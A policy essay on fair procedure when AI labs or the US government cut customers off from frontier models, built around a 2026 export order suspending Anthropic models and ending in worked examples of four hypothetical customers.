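Foreigners have more legal recourse where Congress hasn't barred the ordinary claims. A different law governs the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, could argue in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* that its listing had no legitimate basis and that the process was unfair. Hesai lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in 2025, but the judge at least examined the Pentagon's evidence.

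### Why the lab is better placed than its customer

A cut-off customer may have a right to appeal, though few customers are likely to know about it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, any person "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action can appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau. The rule excludes decisions on removal from the Entity List, but it doesn't mention "is informed" letters or limit appeals to the company that got the letter. The Lisbon bank could apparently have appealed against the June order.

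The appeal would have been awkward, though. The bank would have had to file by 27 July, 45 days after the date on a letter addressed to somebody else. The order would have stayed in force unless the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, agreed to suspend it. Kessler or another BIS official would have had to decide whether to overrule Lutnick, their superior, who had signed the letter. They might also have replied that the letter was Lutnick's action, not the bureau's. A customer that Anthropic excludes under the company's own ownership rule has no such appeal, because the government has taken no action against it.

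Anthropic, by contrast, received the letter and knew whom to call. According to Fortune (2026), officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. Its engineers could write a new classifier, and its co-founder could meet the Commerce Secretary. The bank could do neither, and if it used the model through another company, it might have no contract with Anthropic.

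Anthropic also has more legal recourse in other disputes. When the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, it could petition a federal appeals court directly, and did so in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). It chose to negotiate over Fable 5. That may well have been the fastest way to restore its customers' access, but as a result no judge ruled on the order that had cut them off.

Anyone, including a foreign company, can ask BIS for its records. In October 2025 a federal judge found that the bureau had taken "too expansive a view" of which Entity List records the law lets it withhold (WorldECR 2025). Requests take months or years, so they help historians and future litigants more than a customer trying to regain access to a model.

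### What customers were offered in June

Anthropic told customers about the order on the evening it arrived, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company named the two models, explained what it understood of the reason and apologised. That was good notice for a company with a few hours to comply. Anthropic couldn't give customers a date for restoring access because Lutnick had imposed the requirement "until further notice", according to News Times (2026).

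Anthropic also couldn't give customers proper reasons, because Lutnick hadn't given it any. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* complained that there had been no chance to fix the problem and no formal findings to dispute. It wrongly stated that there was no written order, but Lutnick's letter explained so little that the complaint mostly holds. The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked whether Anthropic had got the facts and a chance to respond, and what criteria and timetable he would use to lift the requirement, all of which a customer would have wanted to know too.

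The money was a smaller problem. Anthropic's ordinary policy is that payments are non-refundable except where its terms or the law provide otherwise (*Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*). However, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by 20 June, though it advised them to check this with Anthropic. Anyone who took the offer had to cancel without knowing that Fable 5 would return eleven days later.

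Subscribers who stayed did fairly well. Anthropic first included Fable 5 in paid plans until 7 July, for up to half of each subscriber's weekly limit. Hours before the offer was due to end, Anthropic extended it to 12 July after complaints, which Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) describes. Counting the days before the order, these subscribers had the model for nearly sixteen days, slightly more than the fourteen Anthropic had originally promised. Businesses that paid per request had less to claim back, because they had paid only for what they used. But they lost work, and Tech Jacks Solutions warned that standard service agreements typically don't cover a suspension ordered by a government.

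Labs promise less to customers they cut off by their own decision. Contracts for hosted software usually let the supplier suspend an account immediately if it suspects abuse or the law requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI both take appeals against closed accounts through online forms. In their programmes for hacking tools, though, they usually invite customers to apply again after a refusal or a mistake. Reapplying gets the customer a new decision, but not an explanation of what went wrong with the last one.

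Anthropic's refund instructions start with logging in, and customers ordinarily download old conversations through their account settings. Both methods worked in June because Anthropic had withdrawn two models but left accounts open. A customer that loses its whole account may have to ask for its money and files some other way.

### Reasons for saying less

Some evidence has to stay secret. A government may have learned about a front company from an informant, and a lab doesn't want resellers to learn which signals expose them. BIS can show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the person suing. That protects the informant, but the judge hears only the government's side. The Court of Justice allowed something similar in Kadi's second case, and left judges to decide how much weight to give evidence he had no chance to answer.

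A lab can usually describe the kind of evidence it has without revealing the details. Anthropic did this publicly when it accused Moonshot and two other Chinese labs of distillation, so it can also tell the Lisbon bank that the problem is the timing of its requests.

Warning an abuser is less dangerous with a hosted model than with cloud storage, because a hacker who has already lost access to Claude has nothing on the lab's servers that he needs to retrieve. But he does learn that he has been noticed, which may spoil a police investigation. Banks have the same problem. American banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them as suspicious, though they can close the account. British banks must give most customers with contracts signed since April 2026 a written explanation and 90 days' notice before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected crime. The exceptions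 are reasonable, but someone should have to approve each one and set a date to review it.

Governments sometimes forbid a company to say that it has received an order. The FBI can do this when it demands customer records through a national security letter, and the company can ask a judge to review the ban. "Is informed" letters are private, but recipients evidently have some freedom to discuss them, since Anthropic announced its letter within hours and Synopsys and Cadence told their investors about theirs. A lab that can't disclose an order can still tell the customer that access has ended and decline to explain. It should never invent a technical fault, because a customer that believes the excuse will wait for a repair instead of looking for another model.

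Sorting people by citizenship can also conflict with American immigration law. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider checking the nationality of employees who use AI. Immigration law forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing against citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, except where another law requires it. Export rules treat these same people as Americans, so a careful employer can comply with both laws. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that its export checks had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

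An engineer on a work visa has much less protection, and she may lose the best assignments along with the model. Lutnick's letter of 26 June avoided this problem at approved companies by exempting their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that he wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners". Vetting organisations and trusting them to manage their own staff is fairer to employees than sorting them by passport, and a lab can do it in practice.

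### A minimum procedure for urgent cases

A case is urgent if a lab sees an attack or large-scale distillation under way, or if a government order takes effect at once. The lab then has to act before it hears the customer. These steps would still give the customer most of a fair process:

1. The lab suspends access and, within 24 hours, tells the customer which models it has lost, who made the decision, which ground it was based on and where to reply. If the law or a live investigation prevents this, a senior employee records why and sets a date to reconsider.
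2. Where an older model would be safe, the customer can use it in the meantime.
3. Somebody who didn't make the decision reads the customer's reply within three days and answers in writing.
4. The suspension ends after fourteen days unless that reviewer renews it and gives reasons.
5. The lab keeps the customer's files for at least 60 days and provides a way to collect them without logging in.
6. If the lab was wrong, it restores access, refunds what the customer couldn't use and corrects what it told the government or other labs.

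Three days is realistic for a human review because Anthropic already aims to decide applications for its lowest cyber tier in about two days. Fourteen days is about as long as Anthropic and the government took in June to review the Amazon report and reopen Mythos 5 to the first organisations.

A lab can't restore a customer's access if a government order forbids it, but it can pass on the order's wording where the law allows and tell customers about the BIS appeal and its deadline. It can also apply for a licence and ask for a wind-down period, like the 30 days that OFAC gave companies dealing with newly sanctioned people at the International Criminal Court. Any further protection would have to come from the government. War on the Rocks published a proposal for an emergency power over AI models that would require written findings, strict time limits and court review. The Atlantic Council's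 *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* would let BIS restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI, though it warns that labs might tell CAISI less if their disclosures could be used against them. Under either scheme, Lutnick would have had to explain in writing what was wrong with Fable 5 before restricting access to it.

### A minimum procedure for ordinary cases

Most other cut-offs can wait. If a Chinese company buys a customer, or a lab removes a country from its list of supported countries, letting the customer keep its account for another month is unlikely to cause serious harm.

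1. The lab sends the customer its reasons and the facts it relied on, such as the shareholding it thinks the parent has.
2. The customer has 30 days to correct the facts or offer a change, and keeps its access while the lab considers the reply.
3. Somebody who didn't make the first decision answers within 14 days, in writing.
4. If the answer is still no, the customer gets 90 days to move, or longer if it has to validate a replacement under banking or medical rules. The lab can withhold newer models during this time.
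5. The lab refunds unused prepayments and says what would have to change for the customer to return.

The 30 days come from the EU's platform regulation, and the 90 from the notice British banks must give. A customer that used the whole procedure would keep access to the model for over four months. Some officials would think that far too generous to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, but the lab was willing to serve the customer until its ownership changed, and it can move the case to the urgent procedure if the customer starts doing something dangerous.

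The cost of review is a better objection, because labs have millions of small accounts. In the earlier example of a lab with 10 million accounts, the check wrongly flagged 99,900. If the lab closed them all, 40,000 of those customers appealed, and each appeal took 15 minutes to review, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six people for a year. Some real abusers would appeal as well, so the lab might need a few more reviewers. That is a small expense for a company with 10 million customers.

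## Who should decide, and by what tests?

In June the Commerce Department decided that the Lisbon bank should lose Fable 5, and Anthropic decided that it had to cut off its American customers too. Some people would leave such decisions to the government, because it has the intelligence and the mandate. Others would leave them to the lab, because it knows the model, or to allied governments acting together. Still others care more about the rule than about who applies it, and would judge customers by risk whatever their nationality, or send the strongest systems abroad only on terms that let the United States take them back.

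### The government

Officials can know things about a customer that a lab could never find out, for example that a spy agency pays a trading company's rent. They also answer to voters, unlike Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who accepts much of the case for government control. Rozenshtein recounts that a few days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky. Amodei also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

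The June order is the best argument against leaving the decision to officials. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, objects that officials published no criteria, gave no notice, relied on a third party's claim and acted against a company already out of favour. The institute expects the power to outlast the dispute, since any later administration could use it against any lab that became inconvenient.

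In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that Congress should create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers and safeguards against capture. To people who fear that industry or politicians would capture such an agency, Rasser replies that the government already acts on companies' unchecked claims, which is itself capture. This reply is convincing for technical disputes like the one over Amazon's jailbreak, but less so for trade bargaining, because an agency could hardly stop a president from trading access for rare earths unless Congress also limited the grounds for cutting customers off.

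It also matters who in the government decides. Kessler told Congress that no other department had reviewed the June letter. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the chip rule and noted, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A foreign customer that wants to argue its case may not know which office to write to.

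### The executive order and its unpublished framework

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a way for the government and the labs to choose early users together. It tells the director of the NSA to set a threshold, using classified tests of hacking ability, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A participating lab can ask whether its model is over the threshold. It can then give the government up to 30 days with the model before any other "trusted partner" gets it, and choose those partners with officials. According to the R Street Institute, the White House had planned a 90-day review and shortened it after industry leaders objected.

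The order asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It doesn't mention foreign hospitals or banks, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

In early July, the US government was negotiating standards that would clarify who gets access to new models inside the US and abroad, according to a Financial Times story summarised by Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but then kept it private (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). They classified the tests and thresholds but not the framework itself, which the White House still hadn't released in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many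 Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models, and a clause explicitly bars reading it as a limit on those already public. During the review, labs are to keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. It is unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner, so an allied ministry can't find out whether it is eligible or what it would have to do to qualify.

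The companies at the White House meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Most smaller developers didn't see it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants it published.

The framework wouldn't have helped officials decide what to do on 12 June, when Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days. Hoefer described the framework as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A review before release may catch a weak safeguard earlier, but the government tested Fable 5 before its launch and still ordered the shutdown.

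Another weakness, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models are over it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that research centres with long-standing government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres have the advantage of not depending on the labs for money, but the Defense Department sponsors several of them, so Anthropic might doubt their independence while it is fighting the Pentagon in court.

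### The lab

A lab knows better than anyone what its model can do, sees how customers use it, and can act in minutes. It can also act narrowly, by removing one ability or lowering one account's limits, whereas an official who writes to the lab can usually only forbid things. Labs have worked this way since at least 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that people could study the effects of each version, according to RUSI.

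Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argues that developers should let people use a powerful system through an interface the developer controls, rather than publishing the system or withholding it entirely. Hosted access is the most common example. The method depends on the developer controlling the interface fairly, and RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what a customer in the wrong tier can do about it. In October, Anthropic listed its factors for refusing access to its hacking models, but it had removed them by December, so it has a poor answer to the question about published criteria.

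Defenders of the labs can reply that if one lab wrongly excludes a customer, the customer can go to another lab, but if the government does, the customer may lose every American model at once. This is true of ordinary models. It is less true of the strongest hacking models, because only a few labs sell them and those labs all have to get along with the same officials.

### What the deciders stand to gain

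A lab that polices distillation decides which of its possible competitors may buy its product, and it loses revenue whenever it closes a large account. Labs therefore have motives, largely unrelated to danger, to be too strict with rivals and too lenient with big spenders.

Labs also want to please Washington. The Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Chicago Policy Review. RUSI says that being a trusted partner can be "a moat and a procurement advantage", and a source told Axios that the August framework relies on companies that want to stay on good terms with the government. A lab in that position will find it easier to drop a foreign customer that officials dislike than to ask those officials for evidence.

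The government has interests of its own. It justified the 2025 restrictions on chip-design software by citing a military risk, then lifted them as part of a trade deal. When Commerce barred foreigners from Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, and Rozenshtein quotes him as writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon was right to throw the company out. His reaction doesn't show that he caused the order, but a foreign customer could reasonably wonder what the order was for.

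The US government may soon have a financial interest too. In early July OpenAI reportedly offered it a 5% stake in the company and suggested that other American labs do the same (The News International, *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases*, 2026). Customers rushed to rival models when Fable 5 went down, so a government that owned part of OpenAI alone would profit a little from switching off Anthropic's models. Equal stakes in every American lab would give it less reason to favour one, but more reason to protect them all from foreign competitors.

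Amazon, whose warning started the June affair, was an investor in Anthropic, a seller of its models and a maker of competing ones. Its researchers may well have acted in good faith, but these conflicting interests are a good reason for someone independent to test such a finding before anybody loses access.

### Allied governments together

If allies decided jointly, no single government could use access as a weapon, and the customer's own government would have a say. The G7's trusted-partner idea and the European Commission's Blueprint both go some way towards this, as does Rasser's proposal that allies recognise one another's security reviews. For example, Portugal's cyber authority might check the Lisbon bank once against agreed criteria, and American officials and labs would accept the result, so a committee would not have to vote on every bank in Europe.

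The main objection is that international agreement is slow. The Wassenaar countries took four years to repair their definition of hacking software, and an AI lab could release well over a dozen models in that time. RUSI proposes agreeing quickly on a few things, such as what triggers a review and what a trusted partner has to do, and leaving formal standards for later. It notes that the EU already has published legal powers to test general-purpose models, so governments don't need a secret threshold to examine one.

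A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the labs and most of their servers are under American law, so a joint decision only works while the US government accepts it. The scheme would also do little for Singapore or India, which aren't in the G7, although a buyer in either country may be no more dangerous than one in Lisbon.

### Risk, whatever the passport

Some researchers would drop nationality as a test and look at what the customer could do with the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called differential access, which means getting hacking capabilities to defenders sooner, or in a fuller form, than to attackers. Developers would promote wide access to less dangerous tools, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to everyone by default, while still finding a way to help defenders. OpenAI's published factors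 for granting access to its hacking models are close to this and don't include nationality.

To judge risk, a lab has to know who the customer is, so proposals often borrow "know your customer" checks from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed them for cloud companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power, which have far fewer customers to check than a lab does. The R Street Institute objects that the duty to make these checks comes from a law against money laundering and does not legally apply to AI companies. That is a good argument against officials who claim the duty already exists, but labs can and do check customers voluntarily.

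The strongest objection to risk-based access is that nationality and ownership can be part of the risk. A Chinese parent company may have to obey its government, however honest its staff are. A supporter of risk-based access can accept this and treat government compulsion as a reason for more caution, without letting it decide access to every model. Nationality also predicts risk less well than officials hoped. The R Street Institute points out that the June order did not stop an American from asking Fable 5 a question and sending the answer to a foreigner.

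### Access that Washington can withdraw

Chicago Policy Review expects the United States to sell ordinary models almost everywhere and to limit its strongest to what it calls controlled, revocable access. It compares this with arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept the best equipment for itself and sold allies a slightly lesser version. But a fighter aircraft changes little after delivery, while the lab and the government can keep changing what a hosted model does and who may use it.

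Revocable access gives officials a reason to approve more customers, since they can correct a mistake later. It also gives customers a reason to refuse, because Washington could threaten to withdraw a model that a country's hospitals rely on for security. Chicago Policy Review proposes reassuring allies by telling them clearly what determines their level of access, when the United States can restrict it, and what protects them from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards, report incidents and limit who else can use the model. The United States would withdraw access only in emergencies, not as a routine bargaining tool. It would be difficult to make that promise last beyond the administration that made it.

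### An ordered test

The five positions disagree less if whoever decides has to answer the same questions in the same order.

1. Does the law forbid serving this customer? If it does, the lab stops what the law covers and nothing more, asks whether a licence is available, and goes to question 5.
2. Is there evidence that this customer has misused the model or passed it on? The evidence has to be about the customer. Its country isn't enough.
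3. Would this model let the customer do more harm than the best substitute it could easily get? If not, a cut-off achieves almost nothing.
4. Would a narrower measure do? The lab could remove one ability, move the customer to an older model, or limit access to named staff.
5. What would the customer have to do to get its access back?

The law comes first because a lab can't weigh it against anything else. Conduct comes before danger because it is the only ground a customer controls. A customer with a clean record still faces question 3, since a hostile government could take over an honest company's account.

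The earlier calculation for hacking software also works for question 3, if it counts only the harm that the model adds over the best substitute. If that harm is *D* times the good done by serving an honest customer, the lab should grant access only when the chance that the customer is dishonest, or will be forced to be, is below 1/(1 + *D*). For an ordinary chatbot, *D* might be 4, and the lab could accept a risk of up to 20%. For a model that writes attack code, *D* might be 199, and the limit would fall to 0.5%. A company with a 2% risk should then get the chatbot but not the attack-code model. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure a real company's risk to within a percentage point, but the example shows why a lab should usually decide separately for each model.

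Different institutions can answer different questions. The government knows the law and has the intelligence, the lab has records of customers' conduct, and a testing institute such as CAISI or Britain's AISI can compare a model with its substitutes. RUSI's tests for question 4, borrowed from information security, are whether access is the minimum the task requires, whether it has a time limit, and whether it is proportionate to the danger.

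### Four customers

**An allied cyber agency.** The cyber agency of a small EU country uses Mythos 5 to look for flaws in hospital software. No American rule has barred this use since Lutnick withdrew the June controls, and the agency has a clean record. But the model is more dangerous than any substitute because vetted users get it without the classifiers, so question 4 matters most. The lab could limit access to named analysts on approved network addresses, keep logs, and review the arrangement every six months. If a login leaked, the agency would regain access once it had replaced the login and explained the leak.

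The positions differ on cyber agencies because many belong to intelligence services, as Britain's does. A lab wary of intelligence customers might hesitate to give them access. American officials refused this kind of customer in June, and it is not publicly known whether their August framework admits them. Cyber agencies would be among the first to qualify if customers were judged by risk or if allies decided jointly.

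**A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent.** A Chinese group owns 70% of a Singapore payroll software company. The company wants an ordinary model to write code and Mythos 5 to test its own security. In this example, the Treasury has not blocked the parent. If it had, the company would be blocked too, and the lab would have to refuse both requests. BIS has suspended its own 50% rule, and a payroll company would use far too little computing power for the November rule on chips to matter.

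The firm has done nothing wrong, so the answer depends on question 3. A free Chinese model would write the firm's payroll code almost as well, so refusing it the ordinary model protects nobody. For Mythos 5, a small chance that Beijing could demand the account is enough reason to refuse. If the lab trusted the firm enough, it could offer to scan the firm's code and send back only a list of flaws. The firm could qualify for the full model if its parent reduced its stake and gave up its board seats.

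Anthropic's current rule excludes this company from every Claude model, while OpenAI publishes no ownership test. Supporters of revocable access would probably reach the same result for the company as the ordered test.

**An Indian refiner with a Russian shareholder.** A Russian oil company blocked by the US Treasury owns 49% of an Indian refinery that wants help with its accounting code. The Treasury's 50 percent rule doesn't block the refinery unless other blocked persons own at least another 1%. A lab that serves it from Europe also has to check whether the EU has listed the refinery by name, as it did with Nayara. If neither US nor EU sanctions apply, the lab should keep serving the refinery, because there is no misconduct and bookkeeping code is no more dangerous from Claude than from a free model. The lab shouldn't accept a contract signed by a blocked director.

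If the Russian company bought another 1%, American law would require a cut-off even though the danger had hardly changed. The test would then stop at question 1. The lab could ask the Treasury for a licence or a wind-down period, and tell the refinery how far the stake would have to fall. A rule that a seller can check will sometimes produce results like this, which would seem absurd to someone who wants risk alone to decide. Officials worry about the opposite problem, that owners will deliberately hold 49% to avoid a cut-off.

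Suppose a start-up in Tallinn sends 150,000 nearly identical requests in six weeks, asking the model to explain its reasoning step by step. This looks like distillation, and Anthropic attributed about as many exchanges to DeepSeek. No law forbids it, so the decision depends on question 2. The start-up might be training a rival model, or it might be marking school essays, which would also produce many similar requests. The lab can find out by asking what the answers are for.

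Question 3 is unusual here because the harm is mostly to the lab's business, not to anyone's safety. As a narrower measure, the lab could cap the account's requests and hide the model's reasoning while it reads the start-up's reply. If the start-up was marking essays, the lab lifts the cap and apologises. If the start-up was building a competitor, the lab's terms allow the lab to close the account, and the start-up might regain access after deleting the data and letting an outsider confirm the deletion.

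The lab is judging a possible competitor in this case, so it has the weakest claim to decide alone. European officials would probably want a neutral reviewer. American officials might have no interest in the case, or might want the account closed because the distilled model could end up in China.

| Customer | US government | Lab | Allies jointly | Risk alone | Revocable access | Ordered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
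| Allied cyber agency, Mythos 5 | No in June 2026. Unclear now | Yes, after vetting | Yes | Yes | Yes, with conditions | Yes, for named staff |
| Singapore firm, ordinary model | No standing ban | Anthropic no. OpenAI has no ownership test | Depends whether Singapore is included | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore firm, Mythos 5 | Probably no | Anthropic no | Probably no | No, because of possible compulsion | No | No, but perhaps scans |
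| Indian refiner, 49% Russian, ordinary model | Allowed, unless other blocked owners bring the total to 50% | Depends how the lab judges control | Depends on EU sanctions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up, possible distillation | No settled view | Likely to suspend | Neutral review first | Cap, then ask | Suspend, then ask | Cap, then ask |

The largest disagreements are over the cyber agency and the Singapore payroll firm's access to an ordinary model. Neither customer has done anything wrong, but a rule based on nationality or ownership would refuse both. Refusing the agency would leave hospital software unpatched, and the payroll firm would probably download a Chinese model the same day.
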